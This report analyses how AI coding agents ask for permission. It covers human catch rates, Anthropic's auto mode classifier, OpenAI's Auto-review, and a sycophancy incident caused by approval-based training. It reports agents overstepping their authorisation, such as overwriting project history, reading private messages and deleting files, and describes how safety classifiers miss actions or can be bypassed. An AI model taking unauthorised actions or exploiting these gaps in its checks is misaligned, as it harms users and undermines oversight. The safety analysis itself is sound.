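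With this many testers, chance alone would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. A bigger uncertainty is that the rate could be higher or lower for developers doing their own work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, while someone responsible for a company's database has a much better reason to read each command. But the testers also met a dangerous command in every session, whereas a developer might go months without one and be less ready for it.

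The drop in the catch rate to about 5% after 50 or more prompts fits the research on habituation, but part of it may have come from testers who clicked quickly all along and so had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

A reviewer could also score well in this experiment by refusing everything, because the published results cover only dangerous commands. But in Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

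### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions in actual use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that was as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

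Unlike the testers, these users had real work at stake, but they had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so those who follow its advice would do their riskier work in manual sessions. Part of the difference in harm could therefore be due to the work rather than the reviewer.

The sample also includes only flagged sessions, and we don't know how often each mode led to a flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but slightly more harm overall. The figures would be more informative if Anthropic also randomly sampled unflagged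 sessions.

Now that auto mode is the default, the people who stay in manual mode will be increasingly unusual, so this comparison will become harder to make without random assignment.

#### Fifty-two real mistakes

Auto mode's weakest result comes from its first evaluation, for which Anthropic collected 52 cases where Claude had tried to do something dangerous in an employee's session, beyond what the employee had authorised. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came only from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier has changed since this evaluation.

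In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but was wrong about consent. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

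This is the same mistake a developer makes by treating many approvals as permission for a looser default, but within one session. It happened even though Anthropic had instructed the classifier to treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user said otherwise.

Anthropic said at the time that a reviewer that misses 17% is a large improvement for someone who had been running with the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully read every prompt.

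#### Outside tests

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with simulated attacks and reported the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen. These attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

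Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents' resistance to prompt injection. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its automated reviewer on. But even with permission checks off, fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this test can't show how much protection the classifier added.

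In a separate benchmark cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that automated review missed some actions that went too far. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined also resulted from ambiguity about what the user had agreed to.

### When people expect a threat

People can do much better than 13.6% when they know what to look for. The programmer Alex Wauters published a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays and found that the average player caught 66.3% of the dangerous commands.

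Players had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They knew the game was about spotting threats, roughly 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous, and they had no other work to do. Many probably came from Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, where the game had attracted attention. Because these advantages occurred together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap between 13.6% and 66.3%.

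Vigilance also led players to refuse commands they should have allowed. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but only 20.8% of all plays combined this with blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players refused a routine command that clears a project's build folder 45% of the time. An office reviewer who refused routine commands that often would soon be under pressure to stop.

Players split almost evenly on a command that displayed a file of personal shell settings, with 45.9% approving it. The command is harmless for the many developers who keep nothing secret in that file, but others store passwords for online services there. Even a perfectly informed majority couldn't settle the right default, because the danger depends on how each person has set up their computer.

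Players missed more threats towards the end of a game, though Wauters notes that they were also running out of time. They were best at spotting plainly destructive commands, missing 11.7% of them, compared with 35% of commands that read files the agent had no reason to read.

#### Careful in one task, careless in another

Even conscientious users may not approve commands carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance.

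People who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the incidents they hear of and the prompts they click through. People working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of the seven action types.

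The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and its sample isn't representative of all developers. Approving without close review may also be sensible if the agent is working on an isolated test machine. The most encouraging result was that people who inspect a "diff", a line-by-line display of what has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The survey can't show whether reading diffs makes people more careful or whether careful people are more likely to read them.

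### What the approval figures were used for

The auto mode classifier that Anthropic described in March was a general-purpose language model with written instructions about what to block and when to make exceptions. Anthropic didn't build auto mode by copying what users approved. It treated high approval rates as a sign that human review was failing, and judged the replacement by other evidence, such as the 52 dangerous cases.

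A classifier trained to agree with users would have behaved very differently. It could have matched 97% of users' decisions by allowing everything. If it had imitated the paid testers perfectly, it would have approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

OpenAI also used separate evidence for convenience and safety when it tested Auto-review for Codex. In this mode, a second AI agent reviews any action that would take Codex outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) measured convenience with requests that OpenAI's employees had approved, and Auto-review allowed 99.1% of them. The paper measured safety with artificial cases, because OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions.

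Users' approvals still had some influence on this test. If an employee had wrongly approved a dangerous request, a reviewer that refused it would have scored lower on convenience. At 99.1% agreement, a reviewer has little room to correct people's mistakes without appearing inconvenient.

Auto-review approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from internal use in which Codex takes 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, the user would have seen 720 prompts instead of three. A 99% approval rate is unsurprising, even from an attentive reviewer, when so few requests are dangerous.

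#### What other developers chose

OpenAI had seen the same habits among its own staff that Anthropic saw among its customers, including a sizable minority who allowed every command beginning with "python", but it chose a different starting point. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In this mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands within the current workspace, but asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before it appears in the menu, and then select it separately.

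Codex can probably keep asking users for permission because its sandbox already removes most prompts. If 93% of actions run without a prompt, as in the internal example, permission requests burden users much less than they did under Claude Code's old default.

OpenClaw, another agent, offers similar choices. Users can set it to ask them about commands that aren't on an approved list, send those commands to an automatic reviewer first, or run everything without prompts.

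Some developers have tightened settings as well. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) describes how OpenAI removed "full-auto", a shortcut that let Codex work in its sandbox without approval prompts. People used it widely in automated scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. A developer guided by popularity would have kept it. Users may still be able to choose the same settings, but they now have to do so explicitly.

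### Rules that people wrote themselves

If people approve too readily when an agent interrupts them, they might decide better in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software, using the simulated day described earlier.

After adjustment for differences between actions, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people whose assistant had a model screening its actions, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the other groups had finished. These additions don't explain the result, because the gap between writing rules and approving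 each action was 25 points among the participants from the original random assignment.

"Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group. Participants personally approved the other 133. Most of their rules were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer.

The effect of this postponement was clearest for private information. All of the assistant's attempts to read private information went beyond its assigned work, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with that work. But only 10 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". When the assistant then asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. "Ask" was a reasonable choice, because they couldn't have known beforehand that every such request would be unnecessary,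 but it protected them only if they later refused.

Before the simulation, Yan had also asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the rule-writing group, 56 prompts about overreach matched an action that the person had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. To a developer who had only the record of approvals, those 24 would look like evidence of what participants wanted, because the record would not show that the same people had said the opposite minutes before. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons after seeing the details.

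In this experiment, "overreach" means going beyond the task, which isn't always harmful. One of the seven overreaching actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 rule-writers who saw that prompt approved it, perhaps because they were glad of the help. The other six included permanently deleting an old timesheet and publicly announcing that the user was travelling, which are harder to defend as helpful. Excluding the airport call, people who approved each action allowed 32% of the overreach they saw, while rule-writers allowed 61% of the overreach that reached them.

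Writing rules reduced the number of prompts, but it did not reliably reduce the total time people spent when Yan included the time taken to set the rules. It might save time over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, including the rule-writers who had blocked the least, so a survey about their sense of control would have given a developer no reason to worry.

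### When users' approval trained the model

In an April 2025 update, OpenAI trained GPT-4o's default behaviour on signs of users' approval. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the training led to this behaviour.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o by scoring several of its answers to a question with a set of reward signals, then adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

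A small change in weighting can reverse which answer wins. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while one that flatters them scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the correction wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

Besides adding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and fresher information, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thought that in combination they might have made the model more sycophantic. We can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

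OpenAI's pre-launch checks relied partly on the same kind of evidence. An A/B test compared a small group of users on the new model with users on the old one, using measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings would naturally do well on such a test. Users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

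OpenAI corrected the mistake within a week. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and had noticed a problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback was among the signals it had been watching, so users helped correct a problem that their ratings had helped cause. Sycophancy was fairly easy for them to notice because, unlike a leaked password, it appeared in the answers themselves.

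OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgment. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned an early trial for users who wanted one, and promised to announce even subtle changes to how its models behave.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, promised to give more weight to people's long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later find out whether an answer was good, as when they follow bad advice and regret it. It helps less if flattery has left them with a mistaken belief they are happy with. OpenAI also planned to let people choose from several default personalities, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and no single default could suit them all. This would let users decide how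 warm or blunt the model is, but OpenAI would still have to make sure that every personality tells them when they are wrong.

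## Which designs keep a default tied to risk, and what do they cost?

OpenAI's sycophancy episode showed that users can approve of a product while it gets worse, so a developer that wants a safe default has to base it on something other than approval. A *risk-anchored default* depends on how likely an action is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, and the number of approvals alone can't loosen it. Several designs aim for this, and all of them have drawbacks for users or the developer.

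### When is a prompt worth its cost?

As before, a prompt is worth showing when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

p × q × H > c

As before, p is the chance of harm and H is its size. Now q is the catch rate and c is the cost of one interruption. Suppose one command in 10,000 of a certain type would cause $50,000 of damage, for an expected loss of $5 per command. If users catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the prompt is worth $0.68 per command. A check that catches 89%, as auto mode did in the same test, is worth $4.45.

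The prompt is worth showing if the interruption costs less than 68 cents. At $90 an hour, ten seconds of a programmer's time costs 25 cents, so an interruption that short is justified. If the prompt also breaks their concentration and takes a full minute, it costs $1.50 and isn't worth showing. The automatic check would be worthwhile in both cases.

If the developer drops the prompt, the expected loss per command rises from $4.32 to $5. The prompt was stopping very little, but the command is just as dangerous without it. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to replace the check with a better one, and does not show that the action is safe.

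The same arithmetic applies when a prompt follows auto mode as a second check. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, so the prompt is worth about three cents per command in this example. If the harm were $5 million, the prompt would be worth $2.85 per command. Anthropic can therefore be right to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes, even though they catch so few dangerous commands.

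Checks also block some harmless actions. Auto mode's classifier has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's first evaluation, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

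With an expected loss of $5 per action, those extra misses cost 52 cents per action. The second stage avoids about eight wrongful blocks in every 100 actions, so it is worth using only if each block would cost more than about $6.40, or four minutes of the programmer's time. Anthropic's agent usually recovers from a wrongful block with one retry, which should cost far less than that. But if only one action in 100,000 were dangerous, the break-even point would be 64 cents, or 26 seconds, so two companies could sensibly want different settings for the same classifier. The miss rates are rough, since they come from 52 cases.

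### Sorting actions by what they can do

Nobody can measure p and H for every command, so designers usually sort actions into tiers by whether someone can undo them and how far the damage could reach. *How To Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposed such a scheme for smartphones. At the time, Android warned people about 124 permissions when they installed apps, while iPhones asked about two.

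Under their procedure, the phone should allow an action and record which app did it if the user can easily undo the action or if abuse of it would be no worse than annoying. Someone whose wallpaper suddenly changes can then find the app responsible and restore the old wallpaper. For more serious actions, the phone should build permission into what the user is already doing. For example, selecting two albums in the phone's own photo chooser gives the app access to those albums. The phone should interrupt with a question only if neither approach works, and warn people at installation only if the app must later act without them.

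Felt and colleagues applied this procedure to 83 permissions. The phone could grant 55% of them automatically and handle another 23% through choosers and similar controls. That left 16% for interrupting questions and 6% for warnings at installation. In the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, a user would have seen one interrupting question for every four apps. The exercise didn't test the tiers with users, so it shows how many prompts they would remove, but not whether people would read the rest more carefully.

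Auto mode sorts a coding agent's actions in a similar way. Claude can read and search files without a check, because neither changes anything. It can also edit files in the project, where version control keeps the earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, unless one of the user's narrow allow rules covers them. The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as deleting cloud storage, turning off logging, searching for passwords and changing shared systems.

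Tiers don't prevent drift if an agent can learn their boundaries from approvals, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests. Someone who approved every email for a month could end up with an agent that sends email without asking. To prevent this, a developer needs a *floor*, meaning a set of actions that always require a check, no matter how many times the user has approved them.

Auto mode's floor has two levels. Most block rules don't apply if the user directly asks for the action. "Force-push this branch" permits a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A hard denial, such as the one against sending code or secrets to outsiders, applies even if the user asks. To take a denied action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, so users can't remove the floor by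 repeatedly clicking "don't ask again."

Anthropic's configuration guide describes gaps in the floor. Commands that match a narrow allow rule still bypass the classifier, even if they include an unforeseen option such as "-delete". Users can close this gap by sending every shell command to the classifier, which makes each one slower. They can also lose the hard denial on data leaks by replacing the built-in lists with their own. An employee's exception can override the company's ordinary block rules. For a firmer boundary, the company has to write a separate deny rule, which Anthropic says works in every mode, even with permission checks off.

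Past behaviour can also influence the default through the list of trusted destinations. After auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code may offer to draft this list from the project's files and the commands Claude ran in recent sessions, which saves the user a tedious job. But auto mode treats any destination not on the list as external, so every addition narrows the hard denial on leaks. A cloud folder could get onto the list because Claude had used it often, and the user has to accept or discard the whole draft.

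Sorting actions by risk is difficult too. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are burdensome to maintain. It may also be hard to tell what a command will do from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

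A command's effects also depend on where it runs. Discarding changes to a file is harmless if the user has saved them elsewhere, and uploading code is routine if the destination is the team's private store. Anthropic now has Claude Code check for unsaved work before running commands that could discard it, and check whether a code store is public before uploading to it. Each check requires more engineering, but it separates dangerous actions from harmless ones that look identical.

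Developers can sometimes lower H instead of having the agent ask the user a question. If an agent copies a folder before deleting it, a mistake that would have destroyed a month of work takes a minute to reverse. The copy uses storage but none of the user's attention. Copying doesn't help with leaks, since nobody can take back a password once a stranger has read it.

Programmers seem to make similar distinctions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents for software work and then surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions, administrator rights and anything outside the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that tools avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.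 They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just a single action, which would make refusals more informative.

### Letting refusals count for more than approvals

A developer can still learn from users' behaviour if it lets refusals and complaints tighten the default straight away but requires evidence about what the actions did before loosening it.

Meta reviews some of its code in roughly this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. Many of these changes come from an AI tool that follows *runbooks*, which are written instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in Meta's live products for 60 days. Engineers must also have rejected or reversed few of its changes, and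 there must be enough changes to judge. A runbook that caused an incident in that period fails even if engineers approved all its changes.

Meta limits how many changes each runbook can make per day without human review, and permanently excludes some runbooks that have caused incidents. These limits reduce the damage a mistaken decision can do before someone notices, but they leave more work for reviewers.

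RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. During that time, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The changes RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them one-third as often.

RADAR receives the least risky changes, so these figures don't show that human review was unnecessary. Adams and colleagues explain that Meta's risk score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If so, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviewed it. A fairer test would randomly send some changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk to human reviewers, much as random assignment separates people's preferences from the effect of a default.

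### How much harmless experience is enough?

To loosen a default based on outcomes, a developer needs to know how many harmless actions are enough. If each action has probability r of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n actions is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × r is about 3. After n actions without harm, the developer can say with 95% confidence that r is below about 3/n. To show that r is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 actions without harm.

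Drug companies use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance also tells them not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. A developer that relies on complaints about its agent would make the same mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

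If the developer's checks find only half of the harm that occurs, it needs 60,000 actions instead of 30,000. With checks that find all harm, one harmful action raises the number needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. The actions also have to be representative. If the danger depends on how each person has set up their computer, 30,000 commands from 30 users are closer to 30 observations than to 30,000. A developer that tests many types of action should also expect some to pass by luck. If 100 types all did harm at exactly 1 in 10,000, about five would show no harm in 30,000 actions each.

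By this standard, 60 days without an incident at Meta is limited evidence of safety. If a runbook makes 300 changes in that time without an incident, we can conclude only that its incident rate is probably below 1 in 100. The AI tool made about 3,000 accepted changes a week, or roughly 26,000 in 60 days. Even if none of them had caused an incident, we could conclude only that the rate across all runbooks was probably below about 1 in 8,600.

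The decision rule gives the rate the developer must demonstrate. The table assumes a prompt that costs 25 cents and catches 13.6% of dangerous actions.

| Harm from one bad action | Prompt stops being worthwhile below | Harmless actions needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 272 | about 820 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 27,200 | about 82,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 2.7 million | about 8.2 million |

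A developer can soon collect 820 harmless actions, but may never collect 8.2 million of a rare and expensive type. Those actions have to keep some kind of check because nobody can prove that they are safe enough without one. If the check is cheaper and catches more harm, removing it requires even more evidence. For example, an automatic check that costs one cent and catches 89% of harmful actions, each causing $50,000 of harm, is worth running unless fewer than about 1 in 4.5 million actions are harmful. Showing that the rate is that low would take 13 million harmless actions.

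The evidence is expensive to collect. If an expert takes a minute to check what each action did, 30,000 actions take 500 hours, or $45,000 at $90 an hour, which is nearly the cost of the accident in the example. If removing a prompt saves 25 cents per action, the developer recovers that money after 180,000 actions. A popular agent reaches that number quickly, but a small company's internal tool may not. A new model may behave differently, so the developer has to repeat at least part of the work after each major update.

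### Testing the people who approve

The catch rate is the easiest quantity in the decision rule to measure quickly. The developer can occasionally show users a planted command that never runs, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. An earlier study of Windows prompts gave a similarly poor result. In slides about how to ask for permission, Felt and colleagues cite 2010 work by Motiee in which 95% of participants agreed to fake UAC prompts.

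These tests involve only a small share of users if the developer has many. If the catch rate is near 13.6%, a developer needs about 180 test prompts to measure it to within five percentage points. A developer with a million users could test 20 types of action every month, and each user would see a test about once every 23 years. A company with 50 programmers would have to show each of them nearly four tests to measure one type of action once.

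Frequent tests can weaken the protection they measure. If one prompt in 1,000 is a test and one in 10,000 is dangerous, users see ten fake dangers for every real one. Some would learn that alarming prompts are usually fake, and might approve them to get on with their work. Others would become more careful, which is good for them but raises the measured catch rate above the rate for people who haven't been tested.

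Tests that deceive users also raise a question of consent. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, whereas an ordinary customer hasn't agreed to be deceived by a tool they pay for. A developer could ask for volunteers, but they may be more careful than other users. It seems a developer should at least tell people about a test right after they answer. The developer should also measure how often people refuse harmless commands.

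### Spot checks and expiry dates

The simplest way to spot-check a looser default is to ask users about a random sample of the actions it allows. A 1% sample adds one prompt for every 100 allowed actions. But users' answers are no better than their other approvals. Salerno and colleagues found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see, such as changed files and logs, and are much less sure how an agent uses data behind the scenes. So a user is unlikely to notice that an allowed command sends a file to the wrong place.

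Expert review of completed actions gives better evidence, but it comes too late to prevent the harm it finds. The developer can save money by reviewing a larger share of the actions with more serious consequences, perhaps every change to a live database but only one file listing in 10,000. The developer also has to store records of what people's agents did, which may include private code. Customers with good reasons for secrecy will refuse to share those records, and the potential harm may be greatest in their work.

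Permissions can also expire. Agarwal explains in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that Chrome now removes a site's permission to send notifications if it sends many and the user hardly ever responds. People interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications. Chrome tells users when it removes a permission, and they can restore it or turn the feature off. In Google's tests, people received far fewer unwanted notifications, while total clicks on notifications hardly changed. Users lost little because Chrome mostly removed permissions they weren't using.

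Coding agents would need a different test for when permissions expire. A click on a notification shows that the user wanted it, but when an allow rule applies, the agent has chosen the command. Expiry based on use would remove a narrow permission that the user granted for one job and the agent no longer uses, but keep a rule that allows every Python command because the agent uses it daily. It would make more sense for broad rules to expire soonest, however often the agent uses them.

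Fixed expiry dates lead to more prompts. Someone with 40 allow rules that each last 90 days would have to make about 160 renewals a year, or about three a week. That is tolerable, but people may renew rules as automatically as they created them. The renewal prompt could show what the rule has allowed since the user last approved it, which a prompt about a single command can't do.

### What stricter defaults did in practice

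Users notice the drawbacks of these designs immediately but don't see the accidents the designs prevent. Google and Microsoft have made security defaults stricter for very large numbers of people, and the results give some idea of how the drawbacks and benefits compare.

#### Signing in

Two-step verification requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a tap on the owner's phone. In 2021 Google began turning it on automatically. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and that compromised accounts among them had fallen by 50%.

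SC Magazine interpreted the result differently, writing that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as those Google hadn't enrolled. The result could reflect a general change in attacks if Google compared accounts over time, or differences between the users if it compared groups. Kim doesn't explain how Google made the calculation, or how many people lost access to their own accounts because of the change. But Google did measure harm, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

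In October 2019, Microsoft introduced *security defaults* for new business customers, a package of protections that includes a second proof of identity. It explained that many organisations "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that the package protected more than 30 million organisations and that they had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers overall.

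This comparison wasn't randomised either. The protected organisations were mostly new, so attackers may have known less about them, and they were less likely to depend on old software with weak sign-in methods. But "customers overall" includes the protected organisations, so the gap between protected and unprotected ones must have been larger than 80%.

Microsoft also limited the burden on users. Ordinary employees had to give a second proof of identity only sometimes, depending on their location, device, role or task. Administrators had to give one every time because they could change everyone's settings. When Microsoft extended the package to older customers in 2022, it began with those that neither used old sign-in software nor had their own access policies. Administrators could delay the change for up to 14 days or refuse it.

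Microsoft says it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers on free plans, and 94% of them have kept the defaults on. Because of the default effect, that figure is as suspect as a 97% approval rate, but it does suggest that most organisations could live with the burden. Microsoft has since made a second proof of identity mandatory for everyone who uses Azure, its cloud computing service.

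These results don't show that people would tolerate a coding agent that asks about everything. Sign-in checks are occasional, but permission prompts can appear hundreds of times a day. A careless user can also approve a prompt with one click, while a sign-in check is hard for an attacker to pass without the owner's phone.

#### Macros in Office

Microsoft had more trouble with macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. Criminals often emailed documents with harmful macros and persuaded people to run them by clicking "Enable Content". In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. The new warning has no button to enable them, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. The user has to open the file's properties and tick a box.

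A preview version of Office began to block macros in April 2022. Microsoft withdrew the change in July, saying that it was responding to "user feedback" and would make the change easier to use, according to the security company Sophos. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that security experts strongly criticised the withdrawal. On July 20 Microsoft announced that it would resume the change, which began to reach the main version of Office a week later. Some business versions didn't receive it until January 2023.

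Companies whose spreadsheets stopped working could complain to Microsoft, but nobody could report an infection that the block had prevented. The experts who objected in July in effect spoke for the people the block had protected. Their objections may have helped bring it back, though Microsoft had said from the beginning that the withdrawal was temporary.

The security company Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* measured how attackers responded. Attacks with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while attacks that used shortcut files or container files, which hold other files inside them, rose by nearly 175%. Windows marks a downloaded container as coming from the internet, but the document inside may not carry the mark, in which case Office wouldn't block its macros. In June 2022, the *TTP Advisory* from Ireland's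 cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland, also reported that some attackers had changed their methods because of Microsoft's new treatment of macros.

Most of this happened before Office blocked internet macros for ordinary users, so the block can't have caused all of it. Attackers may have prepared for the block, which Microsoft had announced in advance, and Microsoft had already begun to restrict an older kind of Excel macro. The percentages also have different starting points, so they don't show whether the total number of attacks fell. Similarly, blocking one dangerous command in a coding agent may lead attackers to use another, and a developer that counts only the commands it blocked will overestimate the benefit.

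Microsoft reduced disruption by making exceptions. Macros still run if they come from a publisher or folder that the user or employer has marked as trusted, or if the user had already clicked "Enable Content" in the document before the change. Microsoft continued to honour those clicks even though it had decided it could no longer rely on the prompt that produced them. Anthropic, by contrast, stopped honouring users' broadest allow rules, and accepted that some commands would now be subject to checks that users thought they had removed.

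### When people switch the protection off

A strict default protects only the people who keep it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without permission prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in one session. We can't estimate the average risk of doing this from these reports, because people whose agents do no damage have nothing to report.

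To compare two defaults, a developer can multiply the share of dangerous commands each one catches when left on by the share of all commands run by people who leave it on. Suppose a strict default catches 60% of dangerous commands when left on, but the people who turn it off run 40% of all commands. It then catches 36% overall. A milder default that catches 50%, and is turned off by people who run only 5% of commands, catches 47.5%. The developer should count commands rather than users, because the people who run the most commands see the most prompts and have the strongest reason to turn them off.

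Users can also disable the checks by accident. Trębacz and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI found a saved rule among its employees' that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with its protections off. A user might think such a rule permits a single command, but in effect it permits all of them.

The developer can make switching off safety checks less drastic. Office makes people unblock an individual file, which takes longer than clicking a button but leaves other files protected. A coding agent could turn its checks off for one project or one afternoon and then restore them. Deny rules that apply in every mode protect the most important things even while other checks are off. Each of these restrictions will annoy somebody with a legitimate reason to remove it, and if there are too many, that person can move to a product with weaker safeguards, where the developer's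 minimum protections no longer apply.

### Who decides what counts as risk?

Every design in this section depends on someone's judgment of p and H. Felt and colleagues thought designers should survey users to determine severity, and drew on answers from 3,115 smartphone owners. Users can judge well how upset they would be if an app deleted their messages, but they are less able to estimate how likely that is, and their answers leave out harm to other people.

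User-written rules don't solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved each action. But Michael and Roesner point out that many proposed systems apply the same policy to every user, although users' needs differ.

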